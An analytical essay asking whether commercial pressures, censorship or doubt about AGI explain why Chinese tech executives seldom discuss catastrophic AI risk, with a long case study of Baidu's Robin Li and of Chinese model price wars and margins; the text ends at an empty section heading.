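# Does an application-first business culture explain why Chinese tech executives say little about AGI risk?

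## The claim and what "silence" means

Executives of Chinese technology companies rarely speak in public about the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, while their American counterparts often do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put at 10 to 25 percent the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman of OpenAI has described superintelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects these remarks as evidence that the people building the technology share this worry.

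One explanation is that Chinese AI firms depend on deployment, revenue and low prices, so their executives talk about products and seldom mention the dangers of very advanced AI. The journalist Vivian Wang set out much of this argument in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (4 March 2026), and Kyle Chan, a foreign policy scholar, set out another part the same month in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The main rival explanation is political. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the silence to "control, not consent", arguing that the state decides what AI is for and that entrepreneurs have learned the risks of seeming too independent. Two other possible explanations are that Chinese models lag behind American ones, which makes the dangers look remote, and that many in China see American warnings as a tactic in the rivalry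 between the two countries.

### The companies

Baidu, run by its founder Robin Li, is a search company that also operates the ERNIE chatbot and Apollo Go robotaxis. Alibaba, whose chief executive is Eddie Wu, sells goods online, rents out computing power and gives away its Qwen models, which developers around the world build on. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao. Huawei, whose rotating chairman is Eric Xu, makes phones, network equipment and AI chips. All five had large businesses before chatbots arrived and can use AI to improve what they already sell.

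Four younger companies mainly make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which developed inside the hedge fund High-Flyer. Tang Jie founded Zhipu, also called Z.ai. Yang Zhilin runs Moonshot AI, and Yan Junjie runs MiniMax. The companies had little money at first. In early 2025, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, noted that Alibaba had put about $1 billion into Moonshot when Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. By April 2026 the mood had changed, and *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word for ‘token’* (Gordon, 2026) reported a rush of share listings. Start-ups that raise money on the promise of stronger models have a reason to talk about the far future of AI, which a search company can ignore.

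### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Chan uses the term in roughly this sense, as does The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Wu, however, has put AGI at more than 80 percent of human capabilities. The ChinaTalk contributor means systems that surpass people across essentially all relevant cognitive domains, which is close to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human across nearly all domains.

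The usual Chinese phrase for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much less ambitious. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for the development of 通用人工智能 in the spring of 2023, some foreign readers thought China was declaring that it would build human-level machines. A couple of months later, an article in the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI and described it as systems that can do several kinds of task. Anyone who counts how often Chinese leaders mention AGI has to check which meaning they intended.

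*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier* (Kanchwala) describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as AI systems building their own successors with little human involvement. Many American warnings rest on RSI, because a system that improves itself could advance faster than its overseers can follow. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. A person who expects slow progress may sincerely see less cause for alarm.

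Catastrophic AI risk means harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. It excludes fraud, bias and unemployment, which Chinese officials and the Chinese public discuss a good deal. Chinese regulators have ordered companies to block politically sensitive content and to keep users from becoming dependent on AI companions, and a court ruled it illegal for a company to dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken the job. According to Yaqiu Wang, the leadership sees ideological control and regime security as the core of "AI safety". So an executive who promises safe AI may mean only that the chatbot will avoid forbidden subjects.

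### Three kinds of quiet

The word "silence" can cover three different things an executive might not say: that the company is trying to build AGI, that AGI could cause a catastrophe, and that developers should slow down. An executive can say any one of these without saying the others.

Alibaba's Eddie Wu, for example, has spoken openly about AGI. In early 2025, around the time Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI hardware, he declared AGI to be the company's ultimate goal. In the remark, which ChinaTalk printed, he reasoned that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine able to do most of what people can do would create the largest industry in the world. His argument is entirely commercial and doesn't mention danger, whereas Altman saw a threat to human existence in a stronger version of the same machine.

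Some Chinese tech executives do talk about AGI as a goal. Chan wrote in the Brookings article that AGI as an abstract turning point in history is "less discussed" among Chinese companies, and named Liang and Wu as exceptions. The ChinaTalk contributor found more exceptions. Tang has spoken of research on superintelligence and on "superalignment", the problem of keeping such systems to human purposes. Yang called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan compared the road to it with the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of the 1930s. These three and Liang head the four specialist developers. Chan's description fits Baidu better, since Robin Li has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and RSI more seriously than most people believe,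 and that some discuss RSI on their earnings calls, though Chorzempa admitted to being an outlier.

The picture is calmer for China as a whole. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the country is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to ASI, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because outsiders have to rely mostly on public statements.

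Silence about catastrophic risk is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, has an indicator for whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and raise them with outsiders. It is one of ten indicators under information sharing, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D and DeepSeek a D-minus, against a B-plus for Anthropic and a B-minus for OpenAI. Some Western companies scored just as low. The French company Mistral received a D-minus, and the reviewers complained that its leaders play down or dismiss the risks of frontier AI. xAI received a D although Musk is among the most outspoken people on extinction risk, so the grade clearly reflects much besides what a chief executive says in public, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot.

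Chinese leaders have not been entirely silent about AGI risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Wasil and Durgin, who compiled public statements by leaders in the United States and China and found concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control in both countries. But "leaders" is a broad category, and the question here is why the people who run Chinese AI companies make so few such statements.

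Chinese executives have spoken publicly about whether to slow down. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that when American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Eric Xu of Huawei replied that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs report and should build faster. Xu mentioned the danger to say that it did not yet apply. An explanation of why executives avoid discussing AGI risk does not automatically explain why they disagree when somebody else raises it.

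### Who makes the commercial case

Vivian Wang's article in The New York Times is the best-known statement of the case, though it is about the public rather than executives. It cites a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69 percent of people in China, but only 35 percent of Americans, said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. Wang partly attributes this gap to Chinese companies' focus on "real-world applications," while many leading American ones have pursued more abstract goals, such as the most advanced model or AGI. People in China therefore encounter AI through robotaxis, medical chatbots and shopping-app assistants, mostly free of charge, and dangers such as unemployment feel remote to them. Wang traces the focus on applications to a "hypercompetitive internet economy," in which Alibaba, ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan fight constantly for users,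 and to Xi Jinping, who has told the industry to put practical application first.

Chan focuses more on the companies themselves, arguing that they compete on different goals from American firms: efficiency, adoption and integration with physical things such as cars, phones and robots. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched much costlier American models on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models for free, then sell services around them. Chan has since told Ross Douthat, in *China Doesn't Worry About A.I. Like We Do*, that it is hard to call the contest a race because the two countries want such different things from AI.

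Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Thompson a reason why this difference in aims might affect talk of danger. Sheehan says AGI is the "anchor" for how everybody in the United States sees AI, so each safety incident and each solved mathematics problem raises the question of whether AGI is near. China's leaders, he says, look at the same events without already having AGI in mind. Sheehan is describing political leaders, but the same mechanism applies easily to company executives. An engineer who is not asking how close AGI is will treat a misbehaving model as a product fault.

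### The argument in four premises

Nobody named so far puts the whole argument in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Chinese AI firms organise themselves around deployment, revenue and price.
2. Their executives talk about what customers, investors and officials reward.
3. Where AGI is not a firm's stated goal, its dangers have no occasion to come up.
4. This accounts for the quiet better than censorship does.

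The claim about how firms organise themselves is well supported, but the idea that culture explains it is less so. Chan attributes the pattern to necessity and policy. American export controls and thinner finances keep Chinese companies from competing on computing power, and the state steers them toward adoption. Customers also push firms toward applications. The Chinese software market is about a quarter the size of the American one, and the investor Jun Xu told Fortune (2026) that AI can earn only in proportion to what office workers cost, which is less in China. If chips and wages push firms toward applications, then "business culture" describes how they have adapted to those constraints, and it could change quickly when the constraints do.

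Wu's remark is a counterexample to the claim that dangers have no occasion to come up. Alibaba names AGI as its goal, so Wu had an occasion to discuss the dangers, but spoke only of the market. The commercial explanation can account for this only through the point about rewards, because investors like to hear about the largest industry in the world and gain nothing from hearing that it might kill them. Chorzempa suggests another reason, which has little to do with customers: Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to rely on American labs' work on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) and security. A company can therefore believe in AGI, believe that it is dangerous, and still leave the danger for others to deal with.

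Neither Vivian Wang nor Chan argues that commerce explains the silence better than censorship does. Chan does not discuss censorship, and Wang does not rule it out. Wang writes in The New York Times that because officials are promoting AI as an economic engine, they "may also be silencing those who are more pessimistic ...". Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have likened worried taxi drivers to Luddites. The argument depends most on ranking commerce above censorship, which is also its least supported step.

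The two explanations also overlap. Executives seek approval from officials, among others, and an executive who drops a subject because officials don't reward it looks the same from outside as one who drops it for fear of a penalty. Yaqiu Wang mentions that Wang Xingxing, head of the robot maker Unitree, tells every interviewer who asks why the company builds humanoids that it makes money. Yaqiu Wang takes this answer as a sign of an "I know my place" mentality among founders, but it could equally be his real reason.

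### What each explanation predicts

Individual remarks won't settle which explanation is right, but the two make different predictions about where executives will say the least about AGI risk and when they will start to say more.

| | If business culture is the cause | If censorship is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Across firms | Quiet varies with the business model: sellers of everyday products say least about AGI and its dangers | Quiet holds across firms, whatever they sell |
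| In private | Quiet persists, because the subject matters no more to the business behind closed doors | Quiet eases, because nobody is listening who could punish the speaker |
| After officials raise the subject | Little changes until customers or investors start to ask | Quiet eases, because the subject is now permitted |

Variation between firms is the weakest of these tests, because censorship could also produce it if officials watch some companies more closely than others. There is some variation, since Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey on safety practices, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

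What people say in private is more revealing, but harder to find out. Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists told Liza Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, that they were well aware of the existential risks, but saw loss of control as a specifically American problem for now and cared much more about catching up. This fits the commercial explanation, that their minds are on other things, but it fits the technical lag at least as well. One software entrepreneur, however, would speak to Lin only anonymously because the topic was sensitive, as one would expect if fear were a factor. Even an interview with a foreign reporter is not really private. Records of executives talking among themselves are rare, so the leaked transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors in May 2026 is valuable.

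Officials have already raised the subject. Xi warned a meeting of party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", and the phrase "loss of control" (失控) now appears in official texts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a body concerned with frontier AI. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. If executives still stay quiet, censorship becomes a less likely cause, at least in the simple form in which the topic itself is forbidden. Their starting to talk would be ambiguous evidence, because the commercial explanation also allows that executives will say what officials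 reward.

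## Robin Li's argument that applications matter more than models

Baidu's Robin Li has argued since 2023 that AI models are worth only as much as the products people build on them. Few Chinese executives have made the commercial case as bluntly or as often. Li has also given his views on AGI, so his remarks help show whether an executive who talks about products is avoiding the subject or doubts that AGI is coming.

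### From Shenzhen to the Time interview

Li made an early form of this argument in June 2023, three months after Baidu released its Ernie chatbot. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Large Models Reshaping the Digital World*, he argued at a conference in Qufu that the number of applications a country builds on its models, and how far they raise productivity, matter much more in international competition than the number of models.

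Li made the best-known version of this argument on 15 November 2023, at a forum in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had launched 238 large language models by that October, up from 79 in June, and Li complained that the public knew hardly any successful applications. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said (Deng, 2023, *Chinese tech companies’ frenzy over AI large language models*). By AI-native he meant products that depend on the new abilities of AI, as WeChat depends on the smartphone. Li called the constant rebuilding of similar models a huge waste of social resources and asked the government to promote applications.

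At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, Li turned from the number of models to whether models had any value by themselves. Liu (2024) reports in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* that Li called both open and closed models useless without applications. His example was a model that processes a parcel delivery order in 19 seconds instead of the usual three minutes.

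At Baidu's developer conference in Wuhan in April 2025, Li extended the argument to chips, saying that without applications, models and chips are "essentially meaningless", however advanced they are. He had DeepSeek in mind, as the title of TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* shows. DeepSeek had startled the industry three months earlier. Li credited it with breakthroughs but called its model slow and expensive, and complained that it handled only text and often made things up. DIGITIMES noted that Baidu priced its own new reasoning model, X1 Turbo, at roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek charged for R1.

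Li gave the fullest account of his argument to Time in a November 2025 interview, published the following January as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). He describes the AI business as a pyramid in which chip makers earn the most, model developers perhaps a tenth as much, and application makers less still. Li thinks this cannot last, because in the end only applications can earn the money that pays for the models and chips, and if they don't, the boom is a bubble. He repeated the warning on 17 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders in Shenzhen. By then, according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026), he was saying that AI spending had yet to bring most companies significant gains in revenue or profit.

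### The argument step by step

Li has made these points in speeches and interviews, usually one or two at a time. Together they form a four-step argument.

1. Training a foundation model is expensive, and most developers are repeating work that others have done.
2. Application makers need only a few models, just as phone apps need only a few operating systems.
3. Models keep getting cheaper and no model is best at everything, so customers can pick whichever one does the job.
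4. Model developers therefore cannot charge much, and the money goes to the companies that have users.

Baidu has duplicated work itself. *李彦宏谈AI变革时代踩过的坑* (第一财经日报, November 2026) reports Li's account of the company's mistakes. Its engineers liked to tune open-source models for their own products. The tuned models did well at first but fell behind once the underlying models improved. Baidu then barred its business units from training models and left the work to one department.

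This lesson is harder to apply to a whole industry, because nobody knows in advance which of a hundred models will prove wasteful. DeepSeek was an obscure newcomer in 2023, and one of the developers that a strict reading of the Shenzhen speech would have discouraged. Li himself said in Dubai in February 2025 that "innovation can't be planned" (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*).

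In his Shenzhen speech, Li compared AI models to operating systems (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). The comparison supports only part of his argument. It gives good reason to expect that few models will survive, but the survivors could still earn a lot. Apple and Google own the two main phone operating systems and take a commission on many of the apps sold for them. For Li's conclusion to hold, models would have to be interchangeable as well as few.

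Falling prices are some evidence that models are interchangeable. In Dubai, Li said that the cost of using large models had fallen by more than 90 percent within a year, according to World Governments Summit's *Baidu's Robin Li Discusses AI Innovation*. But he also told Campbell that Baidu trains Ernie for the jobs its products need. It made Ernie 5.0 good at following instructions and at creative writing, partly so that "digital humans", artificial presenters who sell goods in live video streams, would have persuasive scripts. If such tailoring matters, models are not fully interchangeable, and a company that owns both a model and the products using it, as Baidu does, has an advantage.

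Li himself pointed out a different problem with the last step. In Wuhan he told developers that better models make new applications possible but can also make existing ones redundant. According to TechNode's *Baidu unveils big bets on AI apps and affordable models* (2025), he advised them to find the right use, pick the right model and learn a little about tuning it. This might protect an application from a slightly better model, but it's hard to see how it would help against one that can do the application's whole job. The companies with users keep the money only as long as no new model replaces what they sell.

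A company that accepts Li's argument has no commercial reason to chase AGI, because customers pay for finished jobs and a cheaper model will often do. But the argument does not show that AGI is impossible, distant or harmless. It works only if AGI is some way off, since a machine that could do most of what people do could also do most of what applications do, and its owner would earn the money. Li therefore has to assume that AGI is not close, and cannot use the economics of applications to prove it.

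Li's argument also gives no reason to ignore danger. A person can believe that AI's value lies only in its uses and still worry about those uses. Baidu itself is handing a good deal of work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The number active inside the company each day rose from about 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, according to TechNode's *Baidu’s Robin Li says AI’s next phase is the “intelligent organization”* (2026).

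### What Li says about AGI

Li has talked about AGI. On 22 May 2024, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he said it was more than ten years away, when others were predicting two or five years. He admitted that "we don't know" how to get there, NBC Bay Area reported. Later that year he said AI smarter than humans was 10 to 30 years away, according to Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*. He told Campbell that he didn't think about AGI much and was "not even convinced that there is so-called AGI".

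Li was talking about slightly different things each time. In Paris he meant a machine as smart as a person. In the Time interview he meant one model that is better than anyone at everything, which is closer to ASI. Somebody could doubt that such a model will exist and still expect human-level AI within a few years. Li argued that even an Einstein cannot solve a problem without knowing that it exists, and that Chinese factories are full of problems outsiders have never heard of. This is a fair reason to think general intelligence is not enough at first, but it is a weaker argument against AGI, since a clever engineer who visits a factory can learn what its problems are, and a clever machine might too.

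Li did not give Campbell a date for AGI. When asked what AI would do to society in ten years, he said it was very hard to imagine, because a year earlier he could not have imagined how powerful the technology would become. That answer is hard to reconcile with his confident claim in Paris eighteen months before that AGI was more than ten years away.

An earlier remark may be an exception. In a May 2023 speech to Baidu staff, published in Tencent's *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023), Li said that computing power could not guarantee Baidu a lead in 通用人工智能, because anyone can buy computing power, unlike the ability to innovate. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, so he may have meant only the kind of AI that ChatGPT had just made famous.

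Li's worry about the speed of AI progress has been the reverse of the American one. He said in Paris that he feared AI was not improving fast enough: "It's too slow." KrASIA's *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* (2024) called this a contrarian view. According to Fan's *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech* (2024), he said in the same conversation that he was less interested in when GPT-5 would appear than in applications that could make full use of existing models. The two remarks are in tension, because it is not obvious why slow improvement should be frightening if existing models have so much unused power. By November 2026 his complaint had changed. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026) summarised him as saying in Shenzhen that models had developed rapidly but applications had spread more slowly than expected.

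Li has also talked about risk, in general terms. In Tianjin on 18 May 2023, he said that the greatest danger for humanity is stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings (Ma, 2023, *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*). Five weeks later, in Qufu, he called for laws and ethical standards and said that developers should make risk prevention a priority (Ma, 2023, *Building secure, trusted AI*). His quoted words could cover anything from fraud to loss of control. The Qufu conference was a state-backed event on internet governance, where speakers were expected to say such things.

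The Time interview gave Li a better opportunity to address AI's dangers. He brought up the American campaign of early 2023 to delay new models by six months, and remarked that nothing similar happened in China. Campbell then asked whether the United States had been reckless to drop its push for safeguards. Li agreed that there should be guardrails, but thought regulators should stay half a step behind the technology because they rarely understand it better than its developers do. He admitted that AI would put downward pressure on employment in the near term. He did not say whether the people who had called AI very dangerous were right.

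Li openly doubts that AGI is near and says almost nothing about catastrophe. AGI did come up for him, at least in front of foreign audiences, and he answered frankly. The application-first explanation assumes that the subject doesn't come up. The simplest reason for him not to warn about very powerful machines is that he doesn't expect them soon. This reason depends on neither fear nor business culture, although running a search company may well make AGI easier to doubt.

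Li's frankness is only weak evidence against censorship. It shows that the head of a large Chinese company can talk about AGI, but officials welcome both doubts about AGI and enthusiasm for applications. Jiang notes in *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* that Li has even written a commentary for the People's Daily on AI as a driver of growth, in line with the state's AI+ campaign. Because his opinions are already acceptable, his case doesn't show what would happen to an executive whose opinions weren't.

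### Belief or sales pitch

Baidu has kept training foundation models. It released Ernie 4.0 a month before the Shenzhen speech and claimed that it could compete with GPT-4. It launched two more models at the Wuhan conference where Li called models meaningless without applications. Ernie 5.0 and new chips followed in November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Baidu's Robin Li* (2025), and Ernie 5.1 in May 2026. This is consistent with Li's argument, since he can believe that a country needs only a few models and that one of them should be Baidu's. But Baidu was an early leader among Chinese chatbots in 2023, when Li called for fewer models, and following his advice would have left it with fewer rivals.

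By early 2025 Baidu's lead was shrinking. Lim cites a report that Apple had struggled to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and was looking at competitors, Alibaba in particular. Li responded in Dubai that "you just cannot stop investing" when technology moves so quickly, and that a company must be at the very front. Two months later he said that models are meaningless without applications, which made losing that position seem less serious. The same claim had also suited Baidu when it was ahead. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not make the claim false.

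Li also changed his mind about giving models away. In July 2024 he argued that open models need more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to match closed ones, which makes them slower and more expensive to run, and that they were mainly useful for research and teaching. DeepSeek then became famous with models that anyone could download. By the time Li spoke to Campbell, Baidu was publishing the weights of its own models, and he said that people are more willing to try a model when it is open. He still maintained that openness was not the key to creating value. He seems to treat the choice between open and closed as a matter of marketing, which is consistent with a sincere belief that the money is in applications.

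Baidu's actions are better evidence that he means what he says. Baidu added DeepSeek's models to its own products in 2025, according to ChoZan's *Baidu AI*, a consultancy's account of the company. A firm that thought its model was its main asset would have been reluctant to do that. Baidu's long investment in robotaxis is stronger evidence, because a company is unlikely to spend that long on an application just to support a slogan. Li told staff in 2023 that Baidu had been investing steadily in self-driving for ten years. The service ran in 11 mainland Chinese cities in early 2025 and had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, with more than 390 million kilometres of autonomous driving, as 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) reported.

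Baidu's accounts fit the argument less well. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-driven business brought in 13.2 billion yuan of the 25 billion yuan that Baidu earned from its general business, but income from AI cloud infrastructure grew by 94 percent. Li has said that renting out graphics processors, the chips that run AI, makes up a growing part of profit. His own scheme puts chips at the bottom, followed by cloud infrastructure, models and applications, so this money comes from near the bottom. Baidu's total revenue meanwhile fell for the sixth quarter in a row, and its shares had dropped further than those of any other leading Chinese internet company, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC峰会警示AI泡沫* (2026). Li could reply that this is the unhealthy pyramid he has been complaining about. But then his claim is a forecast of where the money will have to go, and Baidu's results do not yet support it.

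Li probably both believes that applications matter more than models and uses the claim as a sales pitch. He has held this view too long, and organised too much of Baidu around it, for it to be only a pitch. But his comparisons with DeepSeek and the timing of his model launches look like marketing.

### How far Li speaks for Chinese AI

Li often speaks for China as a whole. In Paris he contrasted the American and European pursuit of the most advanced model with China's "application-driven approach", and he told Campbell that "we care more about applications". Yet in his Shenzhen speech he complained that Chinese companies were doing the opposite, turning out 238 models and hardly any useful products. Three years later he still said that competition was fiercest at the lower layers of the industry. Repeated criticism from one of their best-known founders suggests that Chinese companies do not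 put applications first by habit.

Li mostly cites constraints when he explains why China differs. He told Campbell that Chinese developers make their models efficient because they can't get the most advanced chips, and cut running costs because customers have less to spend and competition is harsher. Baidu probably cannot match what Google and OpenAI invest in training. He added that he would very much like access to Nvidia's best chips. This supports Chan's view that necessity pushed the companies toward applications.

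Other founders sound different from Li even when they also sell products. Unitree's Wang Xingxing, who sat on the same panel as Li in November 2026, called the moment the "most exciting" because he expected a breakthrough in the AI models that control robots. Li called it the "most urgent" because companies were not yet making money from AI. Wang also said that safety would become a serious challenge once robots entered more real-world settings, though he meant robots among people, not AGI. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) traced the contrast to their businesses. Unitree cannot sell robots in the millions until the models improve, whereas Baidu has already paid for its models and needs a return on them. On this evidence, what a company sells partly predicts what its founder talks about, which favours the commercial explanation. But it also means that Li's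 doubts about AGI are a poor guide to what the founders of DeepSeek or Moonshot think.

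## Price competition, revenue and what investors expect

Robin Li expects most of the money in AI to go to the companies that have users, because customers can replace one model with another. If he is right, companies that sell models should be competing hard on price, and Chinese companies have done so since the spring of 2024. The commercial explanation for executives' silence is that a founder who has to cut prices every few months has little time to discuss whether AI could end civilisation, and no customers who would pay for that discussion. Whether this is convincing depends on how much the companies earn and what their customers and investors reward.

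### The price war that began in May 2024

Developers mostly sell their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive an answer. They quote prices per million tokens. A token is a piece of text, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. One yuan is about 14 American cents.

In early May 2024 Alibaba charged 20 yuan per million tokens for its Qwen-Long model. On 15 May ByteDance set the price of its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan. Six days later Alibaba cut Qwen-Long to 0.5 yuan, and four hours after that Baidu stopped charging for two of its lighter models, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Kelly Le reported in the South China Morning Post that Alibaba lowered the prices of nine models that day. Baidu still charged consumers 59.90 yuan a month for the top version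 of its chatbot.

Alibaba and Baidu could afford to give models away because they rent out computing power, and a business that builds on a free model may go on to pay for storage and servers. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that a price war in cloud computing had already been running for months. Fortune (2024) connected the cuts in model prices to a wider habit among Chinese companies of slashing prices to take customers from one another. "Business culture" here means a readiness to buy market share with discounts, which predates chatbots. Specialist developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot had no cloud business of comparable size to pay for the discounts.

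The price war was still going two years later. In May 2026 DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent, and the phone maker Xiaomi cut some of its prices by up to 99 percent. 虎嗅's *大模型集体涨价* (2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, publicly criticised the price war, and that Xiaomi then offered users 100 trillion free tokens. In June, Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) reported that analysts described the discounts as a land grab for market share.

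### What a billion tokens cost

DeepSeek, whose cheap models had pushed down competitors' prices, warned customers on 6 August 2026 to expect a large increase in its own. *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services* (Zhang, 2026) gives the old rates. A week later DeepSeek announced that the price of V4-Pro's output, the text the model writes, would rise from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 yuan at busy times and 13.5 yuan otherwise. The price of repeated input, text the system has already processed and stored, rose twelvefold at busy times. One developer complained that V4-Pro was no longer good value, according to *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (刘, 2026). DeepSeek's website and app remained free.

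In September DeepSeek reversed part of the price increase on its smaller Flash models. 第一财经's *DeepSeek官宣降价，最高降幅60%* (2026) reports that the off-peak input price returned to its earlier level, but the output price fell only from 4.5 yuan to 4, still twice what it was before August.

The table shows the daily bill, at different dates, for a customer who sends a model a billion tokens of new text every day. DeepSeek charges double from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 on weekdays, so its figures are for a customer who spreads the work evenly over a weekday.

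| Model and date | Yuan per million tokens | Daily bill in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen-Long, before 21 May 2024 | 20 | 20,000 | KrASIA |
| Alibaba Qwen-Long, from 21 May 2024 | 0.5 | 500 | KrASIA |
| DeepSeek Flash, from 10 September 2026 | 1, or 2 at busy times | about 1,300 | 第一财经 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, from 17 August 2026 | 4.5, or 9 at busy times | about 5,800 | 刘 |

The customer's bill fell by 19,500 yuan a day in May 2024. In late 2026 the same volume costs more than it did at the lowest point of the price war but much less than before the war, and the models are far better. Zhipu's strongest model costs more than either of DeepSeek's. Its cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash charges 0.8 yuan for input, a tenth of the price of the full GLM-5.3, according to 智东西's *连夜实测智谱GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), so the full model costs 8 yuan. On 2 December Zhipu launched the full model's successor,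 GLM-5.4, at the same price, as IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported. The customer would pay about 8,000 yuan a day for GLM-5.4.

A customer's bill also depends on how much of the input is repeated and how much text the model writes. Suppose that 700 million of the billion tokens are repeated input, 200 million are new input and 100 million are output. On DeepSeek's Flash models, outside busy hours, this customer paid 414 yuan a day before August, 785 yuan after the increase and 614 yuan from September, which is almost 50% more than before August.

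Average prices have also risen. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, cites an estimate that the average price of output from Chinese models rose from about 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. Dobler (2026), in *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr*, reports that a Chinese state research institute also found that average prices had nearly doubled within a year. These figures don't prove that the same work has become more expensive, because an average can rise when companies release bigger models. Moonshot's very large Kimi K3, for instance, costs 100 yuan per million tokens of output, two to three times more than its predecessor.

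The price war has not ended. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, beat V4-Pro in most of the company's own tests and costs less than a third as much (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*). Customers who had accepted the August price increase could switch to a better, cheaper model within a month. The companies are now testing what they can charge, and Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, describes higher prices and paid commercial licences as attempts to get steadier returns on their investment.

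### Low prices can go with high margins

People who think price competition explains why Chinese tech executives say little about AGI risk tend to assume that cheap models earn almost nothing. In June 2026 an industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity needed to produce the tokens (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026).

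However, Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's API business aims to earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026). The equipment lasts about five years, so at that rate it would bring in six times its cost. If equipment were the only expense, the gross margin would be about 83 percent. People who knew the figures told The Information that the actual gross margin was 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026, before the August increase.

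Gross margin leaves out research and salaries, which is where AI companies lose money. Zhipu lost 3.18 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million in 2025, and MiniMax lost about 1.7 billion on about 537 million, according to 虎嗅. Those losses are more than four times Zhipu's revenue and about three times MiniMax's. The cost of building the next model contributes at least as much to this financial pressure as the price of the current one.

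DeepSeek's case weakens the link between thin margins and silence about AGI risk. The company seems to earn a comfortable profit on every token it sells, yet it did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey on safety practices, and its leaders say very little in public about anything.

### What customers are willing to pay for

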